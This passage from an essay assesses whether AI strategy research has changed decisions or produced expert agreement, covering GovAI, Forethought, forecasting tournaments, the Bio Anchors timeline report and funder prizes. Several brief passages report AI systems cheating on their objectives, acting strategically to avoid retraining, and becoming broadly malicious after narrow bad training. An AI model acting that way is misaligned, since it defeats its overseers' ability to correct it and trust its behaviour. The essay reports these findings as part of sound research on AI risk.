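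GovAI's recent work is often similarly specific. In 2025, Luca Righetti estimated the effect of AI enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helping them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reached similar middle estimates, with a lot of uncertainty. The figures help a government judge how large the danger is, but they don't show whether a particular rule would reduce it.

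### Has any of this stopped a harmful action?

None of these accounts describes a harmful plan that someone abandoned because of macrostrategy research. Nearly all the successes that 80,000 Hours and the groups list are reasons to start something. This is awkward for the usual argument for studying first, because in the earlier grant example the study's whole benefit came from refusing harmful grants.

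GovAI researchers raised concerns about rules in AI companies' safety policies that let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a risky model. GovAI reports no case of a company dropping such a rule in response, so this falls short of an example of research changing policy. How companies should take competitors' models into account is still on GovAI's research list for 2026.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has applied this caution to its own plans. It wants advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way they bargain that leave every party at least as well off. Its researchers have also studied how promoting these could backfire and are working out what conditions should hold before anyone intervenes. In 2025 they began drafting proposals for AI companies, planning to collect a lot of criticism before making them. Strategy research is meant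 to encourage this kind of caution, but much of the work is private, so outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented a mistake.

Some cases may have gone unrecorded, since people rarely announce a bad idea they didn't carry out, and a funder who quietly turns down a project leaves little public record. But funders do keep notes, and organisations with good reason to advertise a success of this kind haven't described one.

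Finding new subjects can be valuable in its own right. In the grant example, a perfect warning adds at most 20 units. If researchers discovered a grant worth 50 units, the funder would gain 30 by switching to it. Sandberg reports that the Future of Humanity Institute relied on a similar idea, that the best action is often worth many times the second best. Ord had found differences of that size in global health, where choosing badly could forfeit 99% of the possible benefit. But health programmes have countable results. If the sign of a newly discovered AI project is uncertain, its apparent value of 50 may be wrong as well.

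### When influence does harm

The same 80,000 Hours page ends with a discouraging case that predates the field. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which warned vividly of imminent global famine. President Nixon then set up a commission on population growth. In India, many states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or pay rises, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours calls the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

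Governments might have done much of this without Ehrlich, since fear of overpopulation goes back at least to Thomas Malthus and India had a national family planning programme from the early 1950s. Anyone who doubts that Ord influenced the United Nations should doubt Ehrlich's influence for the same reasons. But if influence like this is real, its value depends on whether the researcher was right. Ehrlich took a position on the sign by claiming that fewer births would prevent disaster, and governments that shared this view did serious damage. The people who publicised AI welfare mostly asked others to take a question seriously, which is less likely to do harm on that scale.

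*Superintelligence* is a more recent case with an uncertain sign. Ough reports that Elon Musk praised the book and later gave the institute money, and that Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI. The book also helped make AI safety a respectable subject. Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015. Nobody has shown that the book led them to found it, and DeepMind already existed when Bostrom was writing. But if Ben Landau-Taylor is right that warnings about AI's power encouraged people to build it, the field's most influential publication may have increased the danger it described. A defender can reply that, without the book, the same companies would have appeared later and employed fewer safety researchers.

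Correct research can also mislead readers. A project that began at the Future of Humanity Institute produced the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg describes as widely cited and misunderstood.

### The newer groups' claims

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute made the fairly modest claim that it was "involved in the germination" of ideas such as AI governance. Sandberg adds that its associates did much of the work of building the fields. Forethought makes more direct claims, and GovAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk can point to specific roles or studies.

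| What the group did | Who acted | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought wrote about neglected dangers, including coups carried out with AI | 80,000 Hours, which ranked extreme concentration of power second among its problems | Whether people who switch to this problem do more good there |
| Forethought published research on how to prepare for advanced AI | Geoff Ralston, formerly president of Y Combinator, who started a fund for safety-minded companies | Whether those companies reduce the danger |
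| GovAI supplied a vice-chair for the group drafting the EU's code for the most capable AI models | The drafters, who explained how companies could meet their legal duties | Whether another expert would have pressed for the same text |
| The Center on Long-Term Risk helped show that training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it malicious more generally | OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, who did follow-up studies | How soon others would have noticed |

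The last row is technical research. The center also led work on inoculation prompting, a way of steering what a model learns from such training, but Anthropic was working on the idea at about the same time. Without the center's work, companies would probably have had the technique only a little later.

The groups involved in the first row are allies. Forethought cites its effect on 80,000 Hours' ranking as evidence of impact. 80,000 Hours calls Forethought the clearest example of an AI macrostrategy group, and cites changes in which risks people work on as evidence that macrostrategy is worthwhile. Both may be right, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. The testimonials on Forethought's page also come from people who know the field well and mostly work in it. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have recommended Forethought to donors. Their endorsement is stronger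 because they evaluated Forethought before recommending it, though funders can share a group's assumptions.

In its general defence of the field, Forethought argues that early work on AI risk by Bostrom, Shulman and others led to much of today's effort to reduce it, but acknowledges that they didn't get everything, "or even most things", right. If so, researchers can draw attention to a subject while being wrong about much of it. That is more encouraging for people hoping to start a field than for a government deciding which of the field's conclusions to follow.

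In 2021 Muehlhauser doubted how much strategists had achieved. His view is more independent in one respect, because his employer had funded much of this research. But he was not assessing any one group, and the Future of Humanity Institute could not spend much of its money, so his view is not a fair test of what a well-run institute could do.

### Evidence of a real difference

Better evidence of the research's influence would come from studying how particular decisions were made, rather than starting from the papers. A funder or official could write down a plan and the reasons for it before reading the research, then record what changed afterwards. If Anthropic's early memos on AI welfare cited Shulman and Bostrom and showed that nobody there had considered the subject before, that would be fairly strong evidence that their work prompted the company's interest. The case would be much weaker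 if the memos showed that employees had raised the question themselves after talking to the models.

Groups could also randomise who sees their work first. Forethought might send a paper to a random half of a list of grantmakers immediately and to the other half six months later, then compare the grants each half made in between. The Global Priorities Institute's publications include studies of how policymakers revise their beliefs, so the methods are familiar in the field. However, grantmakers in the first half might pass the paper on to the second. The comparison would also measure only the paper's influence, not whether the new grants were better.

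To find out whether strategy research prevents harm, a funder could keep a list of projects it rejected because of a strategic argument. After a few years, reviewers could compare the ones that found money elsewhere with similar projects the funder accepted, without knowing which were which. If the rejected projects had caused more trouble, such as provoking opponents or speeding up dangerous research, the strategic arguments were probably useful.

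## Whether AI strategy research has moved towards agreement

If strategy research works, the people who do it should agree about more than they did ten years ago. Agreement is also easy to measure with a questionnaire, whereas nobody can yet check whether most strategies were right. But agreement is weak evidence that the research works if people agree because they depend on the same funder, read the same few authors or follow a fashion.

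Suppose a policy is equally likely to help or harm, and each of five strategists has a 60% chance of judging its sign correctly. If they work independently and all reach the same verdict, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If four of them adopted the fifth's view, the probability is still 60%. Their answers to a questionnaire would be the same in both cases.

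There are few AI strategists, and Coefficient Giving has paid for much of their work. Berger and Oehlsen say that the funder's early grants went to many people who disagreed about the dangers of AI and the best remedies, and that it welcomed the disagreement. That makes it less likely that grantees agree merely to please their funder.

Disagreement is hard to interpret too. Two people who still disagree about American regulation have made progress if they have learned that they differ only over how Chinese developers would respond to it. Disagreement within a field can also increase because the field has grown and more people have thought about its questions for themselves.

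### The veterans in 2021

By July 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours over several years discussing possible goals with other veterans of AI governance. He reported very little consensus among them on which goals would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce existential risk, whether engineers could reliably align a superhuman system built with familiar methods, and how a catastrophe was most likely to happen. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, partly because there were more veterans and therefore more views.

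Muehlhauser didn't think a funder needed expert consensus before committing a lot of money to a goal. But he believed people disagreed about AI strategy because the questions were very hard to answer. Agreement had been harder to reach than in pandemic preparedness, which his employer also funded for the sake of the long-term future.

A commenter who had helped governments make long-term decisions was surprised to hear that several people had tried to find good goals. The commenter would have expected them to publish lists of plausible goals, map out possible futures and run tabletop exercises, but had seen very little of this. Staff at several research groups, including GovAI and CSET, had told the commenter that nobody was doing it. The commenter had also found it fairly easy to identify a good goal, which was to equip people with influence over AI to make good decisions in a crisis. One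 way to pursue it would be to make clear who is responsible for the AI that armed forces buy.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work privately, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. People disagreed even about goals like the commenter's, although some critics thought these goals would matter little rather than do harm. That disagreement is much less serious, because a funder who pursues a pointless goal loses only money.

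The exchange does not show whether the veterans had tried properly and failed or had hardly tried. If the work stayed private, outsiders could not correct it or build on it, so its failure to persuade is weak evidence of what a more open effort might have achieved. Little had changed by February 2023, when Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, could find no great public sources on intermediate goals. He agreed with Muehlhauser that not knowing what specifically would be good to do was holding people back.

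### Ratings for 53 goals

A late-2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, had already come close to what the commenter wanted. Just under half of the people invited took part. Rethink Priorities asked them how they would feel about funding going to each of the 53 goals and which goals were missing. It also asked how large they thought the existential risk from AI was and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning the main plan by which humanity could develop transformative AI and get a lasting good outcome.

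The ratings could have shown which goals many experts considered harmful, but Rethink Priorities left them out of its public announcements. It put a summary in an online folder and set conditions on sharing it. At first people had to request access, and later anyone with the link could open the folder. These limits may have made experts more willing to answer frankly, but a campaigner who has never heard of the folder won't learn that experts have doubts about her goal.

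The survey ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its answers soon went out of date. A member of the team later wrote that ChatGPT and the events after it had opened new opportunities in policy, and that the report was still a good overview, though readers might notice odd omissions. The team considered a follow-up in a year or two, but none appears to have been published. No survey of the field has yet measured convergence directly. Rethink Priorities could do so by asking the same people about the same 53 goals again.

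Experts have agreed more readily about what AI companies should do. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported the views of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 safety practices. Many of the practices had overwhelming support, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, with about 16% opposed. Unlike an audit, this practice could require a company to hold back a much stronger model, so it comes closer to the disputed question of whether to slow down.

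In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues suggest why some goals attract agreement and others don't. They describe nine broad visions of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI, which differ in how far governments take part, how centralised development is and how rival states relate to one another. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of the visions, so people can agree on it without settling which vision is right. A larger American lead over China is less valuable under visions that try to preserve a balance of power.

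These ratings are the four authors' own, so they don't show what the field believes. But they do narrow the disagreement to questions researchers can investigate, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, had a similar aim in *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review meant to disentangle and consolidate the field. Work like this is useful even if researchers don't change their positions.

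### Eight weeks of argument

In the summer of 2022, a Forecasting Research Institute tournament revealed large disagreements between subject experts and generalist forecasters about risks to humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought the two sides of the AI dispute together the next spring to find out whether discussion would lead them to agree on the size of the danger.

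It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and other people in effective altruism. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
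| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

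The worried group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 167 times. This narrowing overstates the effect of the discussion, because many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. With only 22 people, a few individuals could also have moved the medians. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the work as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

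Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader disagreed in part, pointing out that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out the first point in that group's own summary, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The sceptics usually found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The worried group cared more about the results of alignment research. Participants looked for questions whose answers would come by 2030 and reduce their disagreement, but they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

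A reader of the results took the superforecasters' resistance as strong evidence against the worried group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and the worried experts had more to lose by giving theirs up. Another had suggested that people who predict something unprecedented can do little but rely on theory, since the historical record favours their opponents by default. Both points are reasonable and explain why more discussion of the same arguments might not have helped.

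Another finding is more worrying if we treat convergence as evidence of truth. Both groups said they would learn a lot about AI risk from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Peers often know something useful, but if many people wait to see what others conclude, a small shift in opinion can become a large one without much new evidence. Strategists would then seem to have reached the same view independently when most had copied others.

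The gap in risk estimates may matter less for policy than it seems. If an existential catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, a 0.12% chance of it would mean 9.6 million expected deaths, and many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. Sceptics and people with higher estimates could both sensibly support a cheap safeguard that clearly reduced the danger. But it would still be unclear whether a particular law would increase or reduce the danger, and people who are equally worried have continued to disagree about that.

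### Same fears, different remedies

In 2023 many AI researchers and company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's short statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders among the signatories, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Berger and Oehlsen (2025) describe this wider agreement, pointing out that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said that reducing the risk of catastrophe should be a global priority.

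More recent surveys of policy show less agreement. In its report on 2024, GovAI (2025) described uncertainty as the main theme of conversations about AI policy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected AI and its governance to look like by 2035. CFR found that they disagreed on almost everything except that governance was failing. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. Because these experts aren't AI strategists, their answers can't show whether Muehlhauser's veterans have moved closer together. By September 2026 the public argument had enough camps that McQue (2026) included a guide to them in *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

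Slowing AI development is the clearest case of partial agreement. In 2021 the veterans disagreed about whether slower progress would be safer. In June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic asked for the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

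That is a large change, but most of it concerns having the ability to slow down. Someone who thinks a slowdown today would do harm can still want that ability for later, so we can infer little from a signature about when the signer would support using it. The employees also work in the same industry. They may know more than outsiders about how dangerous the systems are, but they also have an interest in making sure that rivals slow down at the same time.

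People disagree about regulation even when they accept the same forecast. Amodei wants to start with laws that require companies to disclose more, because the evidence would help governments write better rules later and because laws are hard to undo. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that this is dangerously naive if powerful AI is one or two years away, as he believes. He is cautious because he is unsure whether strict rules would do more good than harm, and his critics think time will run out before that is resolved.

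### Inside the leading companies

People who worry about AI also disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Jacob Coxon, who feared a catastrophe, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and that he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. In the same week Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned that people could lose control of AI irreversibly in the very near term. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger.

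The same dispute divides the wider movement. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate between advocates who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and others who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. Eight days after it came out, the newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, took a public position on one company.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The same organiser was behind the 2023 statement, which Anthropic's leaders signed. Bill McKibben, the environmental campaigner, signed both, so he agreed with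 Anthropic's leaders about the danger in 2023 but rejected their company's way of dealing with it three years later.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the statement's signatories include AI safety researchers, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks said they "disagree on almost everything". Agreement among people with such different views is better evidence than agreement within a small circle, provided they judged Anthropic separately. But some had other reasons to object, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI. The organisers also published the statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when it would attract the most attention.

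The signatories object to Anthropic's strategy but don't agree on what should replace it. An accelerationist may oppose safety rules that favour one company, while a safety researcher may think the company is moving too fast. Both could sign the same text and lobby for opposite laws. A thousand signatures therefore don't settle whether AI development should speed up or slow down, or whether having a more cautious developer in the lead improves the outcome.

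One step in Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder is the argument for staying in front, that responsible people should build a technology before irresponsible ones do. Critics reply that competition makes a careful company less cautious over time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered Anthropic's removal of a core safety commitment early in 2026, which Constantin describes as dropping its promises to pause unilaterally. Critics can cite this as proof that competition weakens caution. A defender could answer that a company that pauses alone only gives others the lead, which would also explain why Anthropic later asked for a collective slowdown.

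Both readings fit the same events. More signatures on either side wouldn't help decide between them, because the answer depends on how fast the other companies would have moved, and what safety practices they would have adopted, if Anthropic had never existed. Historians might make some progress on that question by studying how rivals reacted to Anthropic's releases and policies.

### What changed people's minds

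The heads of the leading AI companies now nearly all agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, although the sceptical forecasters of 2023 still thought this very unlikely this century. Strategists deserve some of the credit, because they made the argument long before it was popular. But Berger and Oehlsen describe other changes since 2015 that probably did more to spread it. AI advanced rapidly, and researchers observed existing systems cheating on their objectives and acting strategically to avoid retraining. This is close to the evidence that the sceptics had said would change their minds. It came mostly from technical safety research rather than strategy research.

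Several positions have reversed, seemingly more because of commercial and political pressure than because of new arguments. Companies that once broadly prohibited military uses of their AI now work with armed forces, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic gave up its promises to pause on its own as competition increased. Coxon, who had seen two companies from the inside, blamed that competition for his resignation. His case gives some support to the view that strategists learn most from contact with institutions.

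Public attention to AI risk also responded to events. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that it surged after Coxon's post and rose further when company chief executives called for a slowdown. By then, researchers had been publishing similar warnings for more than a decade.

Strategy research has done more to clarify what people disagree about than to bring them to agreement. In 2021 Muehlhauser reported that veterans of the field disagreed about which goals were worth pursuing. Delaney and colleagues have since identified particular uncertainties that make a goal attractive under one vision and unattractive under another. This helps funders, who can support cybersecurity without waiting for the other disagreements to be resolved, but it doesn't settle whether they should support a slowdown or a careful company's lead.

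Events are also unlikely to settle those questions quickly. When an AI system does something dangerous, people can see that the danger is real, but not what would have happened under a different law or with one fewer company in the race. This may be why people have agreed on the danger much faster than on the remedy.

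## How to judge strategy research before the results are in

People usually judge an adviser by comparing the advice with what happened afterwards. In AI strategy, the outcome may come only once, late or never, and a funder would learn little from seeing it. Suppose a funder thinks a study is equally likely to have cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% or to have had no effect. If no catastrophe happens, the funder's confidence that the study helped should rise from 50% to only about 53%, because a catastrophe was unlikely either way.

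A longer record would help, but it would have to be very long. Imagine one strategist who judges the sign of policies correctly 60% of the time and another who tosses a coin. One correct verdict raises the odds that the funder has hired the better strategist by a factor of only 1.2. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would typically take about 150 verdicts, each checked against the truth.

Until results are in, funders rely on substitutes such as expert review, explicit models, forecasts about nearer events, prizes and red teams. One well-known report allows a partial test of several of these methods, because some of its assumptions have since turned out to be wrong.

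### Cotra's forecast and the number that failed

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called "Bio Anchors". GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. Cotra made several guesses, mostly based on biology, at how many transformative AI would take. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from the calculations done by every animal brain during evolution. She weighted the guesses and, according to Epoch AI, reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Then she projected how fast spending on computing would grow, how fast its price would fall and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050.

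Much of this was right. Cotra's report predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. According to a commenter in a later debate, the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

The date looks much worse. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He wrote that current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and attributed most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each calculation about 30% more useful every year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

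Cotra's source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra thought researchers would improve more slowly on a task they could not measure directly, so she lowered the rate. Later research showed that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where people have already found the simplest improvements.

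We can check how much this one number matters with a simplified version of the calculation. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. If the useful computation in the largest training run grows g-fold each year from 2020, companies close the gap after 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

Alexander puts g at 3.6 in the forecast and 10.7 in reality. John Crox, who in 2025 updated a successor model by Tom Davidson, gives 2.5 and 12 in *Takeoff speeds update*. The table uses both pairs, on the assumption that algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to each forecast and 3 to each actual figure.

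| Inputs corrected | Date on Alexander's figures | Date on Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2042 | 2050 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 2033 | 2036 |
| Growth in computing power only | 2038 | 2037 |
| Both | 2032 | 2031 |

By Alexander's figures, correcting algorithmic progress alone gets within about a year of the fully corrected date, which supports his account. By Crox's figures, the forecast of computing power caused just as much error. Crox was describing Davidson's model, so Alexander may still be right about Cotra's, but "one wrong parameter" slightly oversimplifies. The correct rate of algorithmic progress is also disputed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) accepts a threefold yearly gain as the standard estimate for earlier years, but finds roughly 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures measure how much less computing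 power developers need each year to match abilities that AI already has.

The forecast itself has not failed yet. In a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year. Barnett still found a median of about 2050 reasonable for that. So far only the inputs have been tested, and being able to test them early is the main advantage of writing them down. If Cotra had published only a date, nobody could have shown her mistake until the date arrived.

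### What other people could do with her model

Several people noticed the weak input early. Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and spending less time on it than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this admission as a reason for distrust. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, guessed that progress would be faster and complained that Cotra had used single values where she should have used ranges.

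In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Her main reason was that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the world. A commenter on the post asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year.

An author can still reach a comfortable answer with an explicit model. One forecaster recalls putting inputs that seemed more accurate into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. A reader of Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had largely fixed the conclusion in advance, and that Cotra would have offset a better figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed. The reader answered that she did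 have room to adjust, since her 2022 update had shortened the timeline through about five other changes. Neither can prove their case, but a funder could reduce the problem by asking authors to choose their inputs before they see the result.

The sharper criticism is that the detail gave the report unearned authority. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that multiplying rough guesses works only when each is roughly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about five, but if all five err in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 32. Alexander found that Cotra's smaller errors were in the same direction.

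An exercise that took much less work may have done better. In 2017 Toby Ord and seven others, including well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, each drew a probability curve for when human-level AI would arrive, without seeing anyone else's. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of them was 2034. But this is only one exercise, and Ord brought it up after opinion had moved towards it. Other groups may have made guesses that now look wrong and forgotten them.

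### Expert reviewers

Reviewers are good at finding faults in an argument's structure. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman summarises his April 2020 review of Cotra's draft. He objected to averaging frameworks that contradicted one another. If they all measure the same quantity, he argued, their probabilities should be multiplied, which favours values that are at least tolerable under every framework. Readers replied that the frameworks were rival hypotheses, of which at most one could be true, so averaging was correct. The dispute was about method, and Roodman doesn't mention the rate of algorithmic progress in his summary.

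Reviewers also have limited time. When Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE, a mathematical model of how AI could automate the economy, he spent about three hours on it and skimmed or skipped some sections. He was unusually open about this, which helps readers decide how much weight to give his approval.

Muehlhauser advises people who attempt large strategic questions, such as when transformative AI will arrive, to address the question directly, give a numerical best guess even if they can't fully justify it, share rough drafts early and explain the basis for each claim. He also thinks papers under 100 pages usually add little to strategic understanding, because they can't be thorough enough for others to rely on.

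Muehlhauser's example was Saif Khan's series on the computer chip supply chain. He couldn't tell from the first five papers whether Khan was making strategic progress. By about the eighth, roughly two years in, he could see that Khan had investigated most of the main premises and possible objections. A funder who judged the work after a year might have stopped it.

A reader objected that Khan's case supports the ordinary practice of publishing short papers, taking criticism and combining the results later. Muehlhauser answered that this almost never works when different authors build on one another's small papers, because the first author's unwritten knowledge gets lost. His advice makes outside checking harder, since few reviewers can examine several hundred pages carefully. Short papers on each doubtful input would be easier to check, because specialists could review them separately.

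### Scores on nearer questions

Forecasts about the next year give quick feedback. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the length of software task that AI could complete by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Her median was 24 hours at a 50% success rate, when the best model at the time managed about five. By early March a newer model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from about five to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

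She could also see why she had been too cautious. She had relied on a rule of thumb, based on the trend since 2019, that task length doubles twice a year, whereas the trend from 2025 alone would have given 54 hours. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog she writes for, her earlier forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

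*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a self-assessment of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It compares the scenario's first year with what happened and uses the result as an additional way to forecast the rest. This makes sense if later developments follow from early ones. A commenter doubted that they do, because AI's success on individual programming tasks may be little help in predicting when it could improve itself.

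Forecasting scores can expose overconfidence and consistent bias, but someone can forecast benchmarks very well and still be wrong about whether a law would help. A more relevant test would score forecasts of the facts that determine whether the law would help or harm. For example, strategists who disagree about American regulation could each forecast how far behind Chinese developers will be a year after an American company delays a model, then check their answers against the result.

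### A prize for changing the funder's mind

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that changed its thinking about AI. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, set two questions. The first was how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, is by 2043. The second was how likely it is that, if AGI is built by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe.

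The judges were anonymous employees of the funder. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from 5% to 50% on the second. Two thirds of an essay's mark depended on whether it revealed considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on whether it clarified concepts. The organisers expected essays longer than 5,000 words to be harder to engage with, a very different preference from Muehlhauser's.

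David Thorstad, a philosopher, asked for outside judges, because people who share a worldview tend to reinforce one another's errors. Jason Schukraft, one of the organisers, shared the worry about groupthink but replied that an outsider couldn't easily represent the funder's point of view. Both had a point, since only the staff can report what changed their minds, but a panel with more varied opinions would be more likely to notice when they had done so for a bad reason.

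Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest attracted 135 entries, two of which won first prizes of $50,000 each (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour. Schukraft added that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its own views.

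In the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft wrote that he wouldn't say the entries had moved the judges' views "a ton". Readers asked which arguments had changed which judges' estimates, and by how much, but the thread contains no breakdown. One reader, who had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, couldn't tell which part of the essay the judges had valued.

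Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI and expects AI to cause human extinction, gave a harsher explanation in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that the funder had predictably given all the money to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, just before opinion moved the other way. Schukraft had accepted that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff, and thought this unsurprising in a contest for challenges to the staff's views. But an essay arguing for much shorter timelines would also have challenged those views, and would have been more useful on the question of timelines. Without a count of how many of the 135 entries argued each way, we can't say whether the judges preferred sceptical essays or whether most of the entries were sceptical.

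A prize like this rewards persuasion. That is useful if the judges are good at recognising sound arguments, but the contest had no way to test whether they were.

### Red teams

Red-teaming a plan means assigning people to find the ways it could fail or do harm before anyone carries it out. Armies and intelligence agencies have done this for decades. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American intelligence agencies tried to make devil's advocacy a permanent part of their analysis. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, calls the attempt a failure, though its lessons encouraged later efforts such as the Red Cell, created after the September 11 attacks. The US Army founded a school in 2004 that taught planners to challenge their assumptions, and many of the military's regional and specialist commands adopted similar methods within a decade,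 according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), of the think tank RAND, found that the agencies were using these techniques more but not systematically evaluating them. In their pilot study of 63 intelligence papers, only six of the 29 from the CIA used the techniques. Papers that used them generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications, but some left their main assumptions unclear.

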